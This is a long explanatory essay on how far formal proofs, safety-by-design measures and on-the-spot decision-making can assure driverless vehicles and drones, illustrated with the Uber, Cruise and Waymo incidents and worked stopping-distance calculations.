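Some events are so strange that engineers are unlikely to include them in any model. In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged them for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training data would have included such a case. An engineer could have added it to a formal model only if they had thought of it first.

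### The street and the object list

Perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and the planner works from that list. A proof about the planner therefore covers only its response to the list. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, checking the planned path against the list does not protect that pedestrian.

An Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona on 18 March 2018. According to the timeline that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce from the accident investigation, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and switched between the two several times. At 2.6 seconds before impact it classified her as a bicycle, then as "unknown", then as a bicycle again. Because of these changes, it never determined which way she was moving. Even a planner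 that had been proven correct would not have received the information that she was crossing the car's path, so it would have had no reason to brake.

Uber's method of combining data from its sensors was particularly poor, and developers now use better methods. But Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to provide assurance for the newer methods either.

A perception system can also detect people who aren't there. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a research workshop, gives the example of a car that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. If the car then brakes hard, as its proof requires, it may endanger the traffic behind.

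An overall accuracy figure doesn't show how much each error matters. Misreading a give-way sign as a stop sign delays the car by a few seconds, but misreading it as a 30 mph sign could cause a crash. Ideally, engineers would prove that the perception system avoids the dangerous errors. This is hard because the requirement is about pedestrians and signs, while the neural network's input is pixels. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, call linking the two an open challenge.

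### The machine and its model

Even with a correct model and perfect perception, the physical vehicle has to behave as the model describes. The 6 m/s² deceleration in the shuttle's proof depends on the brakes and tyres as well as the road. Koopman and colleagues list ways a vehicle can lose braking power, including overheated or wet brakes, worn parts, cold tyres and shallow tread. With worn brakes, the shuttle could hit the child even on a dry road.

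Hardware can also invalidate a proof about software. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that stored values change in a neighbouring row. This violates the assumption, normally made in a proof about software, that memory keeps its contents.

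*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a milder case, a robotic arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it and checked them with proofs, monitoring, simulation and trials on a physical test bed. The trials showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation did not allow for the limits of the real hardware.

### Why wider assumptions slow the vehicle down

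When an assumption fails, the obvious response is to replace it with one that allows more possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can allow a set of behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do, provided the proof holds for every behaviour in the set. The vehicle must then drive as if the worst of these behaviours might happen at any moment.

The table gives the highest speed at which the shuttle could pass the van and still stop in time, for different assumptions about the shuttle's braking and how close the child might be when she steps out.

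| Assumed braking | Child at least 16 m ahead | At least 5 m ahead | At least 2 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² (dry road) | 40 km/h | 19 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 3 m/s² (wet road) | 30 km/h | 15 km/h | 8 km/h |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 19 km/h | 10 km/h | 6 km/h |

If the proof has to cover ice and a child 2 m away, the shuttle must pass every parked vehicle at little more than walking pace, even on a dry summer day. If the child might appear directly in front of it, no speed above zero is safe. The assumptions that allow 40 km/h make the shuttle useful, but they don't cover the wet road or the nearer child.

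Koopman and colleagues call a system's freedom to operate within its safety constraints "permissiveness". They argue that few people would want to use a car that, on dry, flat roads, kept the following distance needed on an icy hill. In the 72 km/h example, if the rear car may be on ice and able to brake at only 1 m/s², while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap grows from 43 m to about 217 m. In busy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the car would have to keep dropping back.

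Some of this caution comes from simplifications in the rules. *ScenePilot* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous test scenarios, points out that a car may be able to steer around an obstacle even when it can't brake in time. A proof that relied on steering could permit higher speeds, but it would also have to show that the space beside the obstacle was free.

The workshop report warns that if developers constrain a system too crudely, it may be safe only because it is no longer really autonomous.

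### The dispute over provable safety

Dalrymple and colleagues believe that developers of high-risk AI should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, and that testing alone cannot provide them. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm.

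In one example, a self-driving car would satisfy a full specification in a stated set of scenarios and a smaller core specification everywhere else. Monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held and switch to a backup system if they didn't.

A common objection to formal guarantees is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, fairly, that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. For example, the shuttle's proof states that the road must be dry, whereas a record of safe driving may depend on dry roads without anyone noticing.

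They also argue that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so even if ε is one in a million, the guaranteed chance of a safe hour is only about 96.5%.

To guarantee that the car kills no more often than human drivers do, ε would have to be about one in 130 billion. This is pessimistic, because most errors in the model would harm nobody. But the guarantee still requires showing that ε is that small. By the rule of three, doing so from observation alone would take about 275 million miles without a single modelling error, the same distance RAND calculated for deaths.

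In 2024 the researcher David Manheim defended a much narrower use of provable safety, for cars only. He proposed building the guarantee in layers:

- a verified operating system core, free of faults such as deadlocks
- sensors with known failure rates
- simple verified code that stops the neural network from breaking the RSS rules.

Such a car could still have accidents, but it would cause them only with a low, known probability. Manheim had first written that it would have accidents only if its sensors were wrong. After a critic objected that the road might be slippery or that the software might misread the road's layout, he changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, such as pedestrians who jump out in front of the car.

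Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied that this is standard safety engineering, which works well for known hazards but is hard to extend to perception. The car must detect when its input is unlike anything in its training data, and he believes nobody can guarantee that it will. It must also predict the movements of toddlers, dogs, kangaroos and people on newly invented vehicles. He concluded that nobody can prove safety in an open world.

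Manheim agreed with this in general but denied that it defeats his narrower goal. He compared the goal to proving that software has no known technical weaknesses, which is worth doing even though an attacker might still trick an employee into revealing a password. He also adopted the term Dietterich suggested, "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that can be proved if the stated assumptions hold. Dietterich proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink those assumptions.

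They still disagree about whether perception can be one of the assumptions. Manheim treats it largely as a matter of reliable sensors, but Uber's sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds, and the software failed to interpret the readings correctly. A car that misreads the street can cause an accident even if it follows every rule for the situation it has detected. Dietterich's objection therefore applies even to the narrow goal. Manheim's proof would still be useful, because it would rule out bad decisions based on correct information.

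### What formal methods can support now

The workshop report was published in June 2026, two years after 30 researchers and practitioners met in the Netherlands. It concludes that formal methods can sometimes give strong guarantees about selected components, simplified models or decision-making layers. In other cases, they may be most useful alongside testing, simulation and monitoring.

Researchers can analyse some neural networks in isolation, but they don't know how to turn the results into guarantees about a whole vehicle. They also have no agreed way to combine results from different methods into one convincing argument. The report's roadmap puts certified systems that combine neural networks with logical reasoning more than 20 years away.

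This is expert opinion, and the timescale in particular is a guess. But many of the participants develop formal methods, so they have little reason to understate what those methods can do.

A separate seminar of safety engineers in April 2024 reached similar conclusions. Troubitsyna and colleagues report successful verification of decision-making and path planning, and recommend formal methods for monitors and other components that restrict what an AI system can do. They thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible. The 2026 steering study calculated bounds for networks with up to about 100,000 neurons, which suggests that they were too pessimistic about narrow properties.

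### Partial remedies

Developers can restrict the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, until the assumptions are easier to guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle its own track, so that it no longer needs sophisticated AI to perceive other traffic. The problem is even easier for a drone that is safe anywhere inside a fixed block of airspace, because a conventional navigation system can check its position and override the AI at the boundary. However, these restrictions prevent the shuttle from serving ordinary streets and the drone from leaving its block.

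Koopman and colleagues propose a less drastic version, dividing the domain into many small parts, or micro-ODDs, with a separate proof for each. The shuttle could then pass the van at 40 km/h on dry roads, 30 km/h on wet ones and 19 km/h on ice. This recovers most of the lost speed, but each proof holds only if the shuttle has correctly identified the conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, to adapt the safety limits to the surroundings. This would make the limits more flexible but dependent on another neural network's reading of the scene.

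Monitoring the assumptions during operation has a similar weakness, and the warning may also come too late. Suppose the shuttle brakes at 6 m/s² for 5 m and then reaches a patch of ice, where it can brake at only 1 m/s². It will need another 32 m to stop, even if a monitor detects the ice at once. Monitoring works better for gradual changes, such as rain or worn brakes, if the shuttle can slow down before it reaches the van. On the debris-catching arm, monitors detected faults that the engineers introduced deliberately. This is good evidence that the monitors can detect those faults, but not that they can detect faults nobody had thought of.

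Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes perception contracts, which deal with imperfect perception by setting bounds on the error in a neural network's output. Researchers prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the error stays within those bounds, then estimate statistically how reliably the network meets them. For example, the shuttle's proof could allow for an error of 1 m in the child's position if the shuttle slowed to 38.6 km/h. But the estimate is only as reliable as the sample of streets and weather behind it, and a bound on position error doesn't cover a child whom the network fails to detect.

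Engineers can avoid verifying the most complex software by proving only selected components. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) reports a trial with a full-size autonomous racing car, driven in the rain at up to 20 m/s (72 km/h). The researchers certified only a recovery mode, which steers the car back to a more conservative line, and used a monitor to trigger it. Between recoveries, the car followed its faster, uncertified normal racing line without interference.

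The trial shows that this approach can run in real time on a real vehicle on a wet track. It is weaker evidence about city streets, because the certificate covered the car's sideways movement relative to a known course. A shuttle would also need a recovery that works when a child steps into its path, and proving that recovery works would again depend on how well the shuttle can brake and whether it has detected the child.

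## What does safety by design contribute?

Safety by design limits the harm that a system's mistakes can cause. For example, a shuttle that never exceeds 20 km/h can do less harm than one that travels at 40 km/h, even if its software makes the same mistakes.

Engineers call a system "safe by design" for at least three reasons. They may have removed a hazard, for example by making the vehicle slow or light, or by keeping people away from it. They may have added a backup, a monitor or a safe stop to contain failures. Or they may have followed a disciplined process, such as the hazard analysis in ISO 26262. A speed limit physically limits the harm, a backup makes harm less likely, and a process is mainly a reason to trust the engineers. A company that doesn't separate these meanings can make a well-documented process sound like a physical limit.

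### Removing the hazard

On a wet road, the shuttle needs 26.1 m to stop from 40 km/h. At 20 km/h it travels 2.8 m before the brakes engage and 5.1 m while braking, so it stops in about 7.9 m. The table uses the braking figures from the earlier examples to compare the two speeds when a child steps out.

| Road and distance to the child | At 40 km/h | At 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, 16 m | stops in 15.8 m | stops in 5.3 m |
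| Wet, 16 m | hits her at 28 km/h | stops in 7.9 m |
| Ice, 16 m | hits her at 36 km/h | hits her at 8 km/h |
| Wet, 5 m | hits her at 40 km/h | hits her at 15 km/h |

In the last two rows the collision still happens, but the cap makes it much milder, because at 15 km/h the shuttle has about a seventh of the kinetic energy it has at 40 km/h. Unlike a proof that assumes a dry road, a low speed still helps when conditions are worse than the engineers expected.

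The argument depends on a working speed limiter, preferably one that the driving software can't override. It also depends on slow driving not creating a new hazard. For example, drivers stuck behind a shuttle at 20 km/h may overtake it into oncoming traffic.

Running the shuttle at 20 km/h instead of 40 km/h also makes trips longer and requires more shuttles. Suppose the route is 6 km long and the shuttle spends six minutes at stops in each direction. At a steady 40 km/h, a round trip takes 30 minutes, and three shuttles can provide a service every ten minutes. At 20 km/h, the round trip takes 48 minutes, and the operator needs five shuttles to provide the same service. A passenger who rides from end to end spends 24 minutes on board instead of 15. Traffic lights and queues would narrow the gap, because the shuttle could rarely hold 40 km/h.

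The operator could apply the cap only beside parked vehicles. If a quarter of the route has parked vehicles beside it, each one-way trip takes about two minutes longer instead of nine. But the shuttle then has to recognise parked vehicles, so the safety argument depends on perception again. A map of parking bays would avoid that dependence, except where someone has parked illegally.

Reducing a vehicle's mass does little to protect a pedestrian if the vehicle is still much heavier than the person it hits. If a three-tonne shuttle hits a 30 kg child and the two move on together, the child reaches about 99% of the shuttle's speed before impact. Halving the shuttle's mass lowers this only to 98%. For a 30 kg delivery robot the figure is 50%, so low mass is a much stronger safety argument for small robots than for vehicles that carry passengers.

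Separating people from vehicles removes the hazard most completely. London's Docklands Light Railway runs its trains automatically, and McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, note that such systems have good safety records. Physical barriers keep people off the tracks, and signals control the trains. Because these records come from automation behind barriers, they are weak evidence about the safety of a shuttle on an ordinary street.

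### Limiting exposure: the drone method

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a developed method for basing a drone's safety argument on how many people are exposed to harm. It comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, and regulators in the European Union and Britain use it to authorise flights. An operator first works out how many people a falling drone could hit, and then how reliable the drone has to be. The target is at most one death on the ground per million flight hours.

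Suppose a falling drone would kill anyone within an area of 20 m². Over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, the average crash would kill 0.001 people. The operator could then lose control once in 1,000 hours and still meet the target. Over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the average crash would kill 0.1 people, so the operator could lose control only once in 100,000 hours.

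SORA replaces this calculation with classes. The operator looks up a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the population density below it. A separate class covers the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The two classes together determine a level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence about the drone's design, maintenance and crew. The table applies version 2.5 of the method to a drone up to 3 m across, flying at up to 35 m/s where it is very unlikely to meet other aircraft.

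| Ground below | Ground risk class | Level | Tolerable loss of control, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area that the operator keeps clear of the public | 1 | I | once in 10 hours |
| Farmland, under 50 people per km² | 4 | III | once in 1,000 hours |
| Town, under 5,000 people per km² | 6 | V | once in 100,000 hours |
| Same town, with a parachute of the highest grade | 4 | III | once in 1,000 hours |

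By the rule of three, about 3,000 hours without a loss of control would support the safety claim for flying over farmland, compared with 300,000 hours for the town. Choosing where to fly therefore makes it practical to support the claim with ordinary testing, without proving that the navigation software is nearly perfect or even explaining how it works.

The argument fails if the drone leaves the area. A drone that is acceptable over farmland may be unacceptable over the town next to it, so SORA also requires measures to keep the drone inside its planned volume, and these are stricter where the neighbouring area is more crowded. The population figure can also be wrong on the day of the flight, for example when a field that is usually almost empty is hosting a festival.

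Street vehicles benefit much less from this method. A drone operator can often choose a route over empty land, but a shuttle has to go where its passengers are.

### Two channels and the causes they share

When engineers cannot remove a hazard, they try to contain the failures that would turn it into harm. The simplest way is redundancy, in which two channels do the same job and the system fails only if both fail.

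Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. Now suppose 1% of each channel's failures have a cause, such as a power fault, that also disables the other channel. These shared failures occur once in a million hours, so both channels fail together about 100 times as often as they would if all failures were independent.

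If each channel becomes ten times more reliable and the shared portion stays at 1%, the real joint failure rate falls only tenfold, while the estimate that assumes independence falls 100-fold. At that point, engineers gain more from removing shared causes than from improving either channel.

It is also hard to show that the shared portion is small. To show with 95% confidence, by observation, that it is below 1%, a developer must see about 300 failures of one channel during which the other keeps working. At one failure per 10,000 hours, this takes three million hours. Showing that shared causes produce no more than one joint failure in 100 million hours would take 300 million hours, as long as testing the complete system directly.

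Mobileye's case for redundancy depends on avoiding that test. The company has developed one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, each meant to be good enough to drive the car. It calls this True Redundancy and says it reduces the driving needed for validation from 100 million hours to the square root of that, 10,000 hours.

The saving depends on the systems failing independently. In their 2017 paper on RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye use a weaker condition, that the joint failure probability is at most a modest constant c times the product of the separate probabilities. In the example with 1% shared failures, c is about 100. They give physical reasons to expect c to be low. Bad weather can blind a camera but hardly affects radar, while stray metal objects interfere with radar but not with a camera. Fog affects both cameras and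 lidar, but they argue that the errors differ, since the camera tends to miss real objects and the lidar tends to report objects that aren't there.

These are good reasons to expect some independence, but they don't show how much there is. The best-known measurement comes from software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The students worked separately, all using the same specification. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs.

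Most versions were very reliable, but on 1,255 of the inputs at least two versions failed together. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 130 times. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Some inputs were harder than others, and versions written by programmers who had never spoken to each other failed on the same ones.

The experiment used students and a small program, so its tenfold excess doesn't carry over to cars. But it does refute the assumption that using separate teams is enough to make failures independent. Mobileye's systems differ more than Knight and Leveson's programs did, because they sense the world in physically different ways, but the same situations may still be difficult for both. A person lying on the road, half hidden by another car, is hard for every kind of sensor to detect. Redundant perception also can't correct mistakes in components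 that use the output of both systems, such as the planner.

### A complex controller and a simple checker

Redundant channels can differ in capability. Many designs pair a complex controller with a simple checker that can stop it, such as Selvaraj and colleagues' safety controller or Jackson and colleagues' lidar monitor. Harm then occurs only if the controller does something dangerous and the checker misses it.

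Pairing a controller with a smaller checker shifts the safety argument to the checker. ISO 26262 lets engineers put the strict requirements on the checker and ordinary ones on the controller, provided they can show that the two are sufficiently independent.

A checker for the shuttle might brake whenever its own radar detects something inside the stopping distance. Such a checker works only if a short rule can separate dangerous actions from safe ones, and a rule that simple will also block some safe actions. For example, it may make the shuttle brake for a pedestrian who is waiting at the kerb.

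Those false alarms are also a risk. Suppose the controller does something dangerous once every 1,000 hours and the checker misses 1% of these cases, or one every 100,000 hours. If the checker also brakes needlessly once every ten hours, and one in 10,000 of those stops injures someone, for instance in a rear-end collision, then false alarms cause one injury every 100,000 hours, as often as the checker misses a danger. Making the checker more sensitive would reduce the misses but add false alarms.

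One checker is rarely enough. The safety case templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Britain's defence laboratory use three guards around a machine-learning component, to protect against unsuitable surroundings, faults in the component and unsafe behaviour. The templates also require engineers to justify the combination of guards and to list "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be wrong. An obvious defeater would be that all three guards rely on the same camera.

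Other engineers prefer to build the limits into the controller. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes such a planner at the British company Five AI and calls it "safe by design", another meaning of the phrase. The planner treats avoiding collisions and staying within road boundaries as hard constraints and comfort as a preference, then searches for the best path that satisfies the constraints. To save time, a neural network trained on a slower planner's output generates a starting path, and a short optimisation step corrects it. Hawasly and colleagues acknowledge that this step may not find a solution in the time available, and the constraints may then not hold. A planner with built-in limits therefore still needs a safe fallback for when it has no acceptable plan.

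### When pulling over does the harm

For a driverless car, the safe action is usually to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane or pulling over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE J3016 defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible, and the document excludes safety from its scope.

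The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why this matters. A human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 ft at up to 7.7 mph.

This second movement was the fallback. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose whether to stay put or pull over after a collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had an inaccurate position for the pedestrian and classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already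 in the outermost lane, where a pullover should end, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the car's position as a stopping place.

The fallback and the system it was meant to back up therefore shared a common-cause failure. The perception system had lost the pedestrian, even though one of the car's cameras had her legs in view throughout. The fallback used the same faulty track to decide whether moving was safe.

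A much cruder check ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, so one rear wheel turned differently from the others. This mismatch put the car into a degraded mode that stopped it. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 ft. The wheel check didn't need to recognise a person and, unlike the fallback, didn't depend on the pedestrian's position.

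Remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for remote confirmation. Koopman suspects that bad publicity about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic had encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. Exponent agrees that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

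Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by then. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so road testing was unlikely to reveal the flaw in the fallback before someone was hurt.

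### When waiting does the harm

Two years later, Waymo's cars in the same city caused trouble by waiting. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

For most of the afternoon this worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 pm requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at intersections while traffic built up around them. Fortune (2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

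In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion.

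The city's account is more critical. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is apparently the number of stops, since only 829 vehicles were in the area.

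A stationary car can therefore do serious harm without touching anyone.

The power cut was a common-cause failure across the fleet. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Seven assistants could keep up if the requests were evenly spread, and 20 would leave a generous margin. If a power cut makes every car ask ten times an hour, 8,000 requests arrive each hour and the 20 assistants can answer only 2,400. These numbers are invented, and Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars it has per remote operator. But any staffing level that assumes cars need help independently of each other will fail in the same way when one event affects every car.

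Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars first. The center suggests that this is difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. It has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as having no power so that cars there send fewer requests. The CPUC (2026) records that in May 2026, at its staff's request, Waymo also supplied procedures for protecting riders during operational disruptions. The new measures address this kind of power cut, but an earthquake that also damaged the mobile network could leave cars unable to reach an assistant.

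The two events seem to call for opposite remedies, and both can be right. The Cruise car should have waited for a person, since collisions with pedestrians are rare enough for an assistant to review each one. The Waymo cars waited too long for a person during a power cut, which affects hundreds of cars at once. A developer therefore can't choose one fallback for every situation. The car has to recognise which situation it is in, and its perception may have just failed.

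The problem is harder for a drone because it can't simply stop. If it loses power it comes down, and a parachute reduces the force of the impact but gives little control over where it lands. Its safest option depends mostly on what is below, so SORA assesses the area under the flight path before take-off.

### What a disciplined process adds

Could a better process have found these problems in advance? ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. Koopman reports that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car. The car behaved as it was built to, but its abilities were inadequate for the situation.

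ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers this gap. Engineers who follow it look for situations in which a system does harm because its sensors, algorithms or specification have limits, even though nothing in it is broken. Typical examples are a hidden pedestrian and a wrong lane edge on a map. In this kind of analysis, engineers could have examined what the pullover would do if the car misjudged a pedestrian's location.

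McDermid and colleagues extend the idea to autonomous systems in general with an eight-phase process. It starts with the operating context and hazardous scenarios and ends with verification. Engineers specify safe behaviour for both normal and abnormal conditions, trace the effects of missed detections, and plan what the system will do outside its intended conditions. In a separate analysis, they look for decisions that would be dangerous even if the system perceived its surroundings perfectly. The older rules still apply, including the search for single points of failure, which are components whose failure alone can cause an accident.

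Such a process supports a safety claim less directly than a speed limit does. It gives reasons to think that the engineers found and dealt with the important hazards, but it assumes they could imagine those hazards. McDermid and colleagues think that in complex surroundings, engineers can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario. A scenario that nobody imagines therefore gets no safeguard. Koopman reports that after the crash, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". He responds that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical analysis.

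The analysis also has to cover the right system. Engineers analysing the hazards of a single Waymo car might have concluded that a two-minute wait at a dark junction was a nuisance and that asking a person for help was a sensible precaution. To find the danger, they would have had to analyse the fleet, the remote assistants and the city's emergency services together.

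## How does the argument from systematic decision-making work?

The argument from systematic decision-making is that a vehicle can be safe even in a situation nobody anticipated, as long as it can work out at the time which of its options will stay safe whatever happens next. Hazard analysis, by contrast, protects people only in scenarios that someone imagined beforehand.

### Fixed responses and choices made on the spot

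Engineers can fix a vehicle's responses in advance by writing rules, such as stopping at a red light, or by training a neural network on examples. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (Iberraken and Adouane, 2023) describes NVIDIA's PilotNet, which learned to turn the pixels from one front camera directly into steering commands by copying human drivers. May Mobility's white paper calls both approaches "early commitment", because the link between situation and response is set before the vehicle starts driving. The company calls its own approach "least commitment", because the software chooses an action only when it has to act.

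May Mobility's main argument is that there are too many possible situations for anyone to write or train a response to each one. If 20 things, such as a yellow light or a pedestrian at the kerb, may each be present or absent, there are over a million combinations. But an engineer who can model how each thing behaves needs only 20 models, and a simulator can combine the models for whichever things are present.

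The contrast is less sharp than the company suggests. A trained network also responds, sometimes well, to images it has never received before. And May Mobility's engineers still fix much in advance, including the vehicle's possible behaviours and the models of other people, so the software only decides which behaviour to use on the road.

### Multi-policy decision-making, step by step

May Mobility's method began at the University of Michigan. Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues (2015), in *MPDM*, introduced multi-policy decision-making, and one of them, Edwin Olson, went on to co-found May Mobility and run it. A policy in this method keeps reacting while it runs. "Follow the lane", for example, means braking if the car in front brakes. About once a second, the software

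- drops the policies that don't apply, such as a move to the right from the rightmost lane
- simulates each remaining policy for the next ten seconds, with every nearby vehicle following a policy of its own
- scores each simulation for progress, lane choice and comfort
- switches to the policy with the best score.

The simulated drivers react to the vehicle as well as to each other. Suppose the gap the vehicle could merge into is slightly too small. Software that predicts a constant speed for the car behind the gap will wait for that car to pass. In the multi-policy simulation, that car's driver slows down to make room, so merging gets a good score.

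In early tests, the team's car overtook a slower, human-driven car 14 times on a closed track. The team tested merging only in simulation, where the other drivers behaved exactly as the planner predicted because both used the same driver model. These tests show that the method works when its predictions are right, but they provide little evidence of how often that happens on a public road.

The mathematical basis is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. The vehicle can't observe the full state of the world, such as another driver's intentions, so it works with probabilities. The ideal policy π* is the one with the highest expected total reward up to a time horizon H:

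π* = argmax E[R(x₀) + R(x₁) + … + R(x_H)]

Here xₜ is the state of all the vehicles at time t, and R is the reward for that state. Solving this exactly is infeasible in traffic. If four vehicles each choose one of five actions every second for ten seconds, there are 5⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 9 × 10²⁷. If each vehicle instead follows one of five policies for the whole ten seconds, there are only 5⁴, or 625. However, the vehicle will never consider the best action if none of the policies includes it.

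The 2015 version assumed that the software knew which policy every other driver was following. In *Multipolicy Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving via Changepoint-based Behavior Prediction*, Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues use the last 30 seconds of a car's movement to estimate the probability that it is following each policy, then simulate several combinations of policies.

May Mobility says its commercial software compares 6 to 12 policies and simulates hundreds of futures, five times a second. Ten policies with 200 futures each would mean 10,000 simulations a second.

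At 40 km/h, the shuttle travels 2.2 m between decisions even when it makes five a second, compared with 11 m at the original rate of one a second. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their selection procedure is too slow for emergencies, so they require every policy to respond safely by itself. If a child runs out just after a decision, the current policy has to brake without waiting for the next one. The safety argument therefore needs separate support for each policy, such as a proof of its stopping distance.

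### Three options beside the van

The shuttle approaching the parked van could stay at 40 km/h, slow to 20 km/h, or stay at 40 km/h but move 1 m towards the middle of the road. The table compares these options on a dry road, using the same braking figures as before.

| What happens | Keep speed | Slow down | Move over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps out | passes | passes a few seconds later | passes |
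| A child takes one step out, 10 m ahead, and stops | hits her at 30 km/h | stops 4.7 m short | passes close to her |
| A child runs across, 10 m ahead | hits her at 30 km/h | stops 4.7 m short | hits her at 30 km/h |
| An oncoming car strays to the centre line | passes | passes | hits it or narrowly misses |

Only slowing down survives May Mobility's rejection rule, because each of the other options leads to a collision in at least one future.

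Galceran and colleagues instead choose the policy with the best average result, because they found that considering only the worst case can easily make a car too cautious. Suppose the shuttle loses 5 points for the delay if it slows down and 100,000 if it hits a child. If a child runs out once in 10,000 passes, keeping its speed loses the shuttle 10 points on average, so it slows down. At once in 100,000 passes, the average loss is only 1 point, so it doesn't slow down.

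Under the rejection rule, deciding which actions are plausible still means weighing a child's safety against a few seconds' delay. May Mobility counts an action as plausible if it is physically possible and fits the person's movements over the past few seconds. A child hidden behind a van has no observed movements, so someone has to decide whether to include her and how close she might be, as in a formal proof.

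The rule also needs a fallback for when it rejects every policy, and the white paper doesn't describe one. In practice, the vehicles often wait. Tech Brew's *What we learned during a ride-along in a driverless May Mobility minivan* describes a 2025 trip on which the van stopped behind a garbage truck and waited for it to finish, although a human driver might have gone around. Olson said the van "might not have done the perfect thing, but it did a safe thing". Waiting was probably safe in a car park, but Waymo's cars in San Francisco showed that it can also do harm.

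### Plans that branch

The shuttle could slow down for the next second, then speed up if the space behind the van is empty or stop if somebody is there. This is a contingency plan, which has a common beginning and a separate continuation for each way events might develop. It is often less cautious than a single plan that has to suit every possible outcome, because it allows for what the shuttle will learn on the way. The common beginning must still leave the shuttle enough room to handle the worst case.

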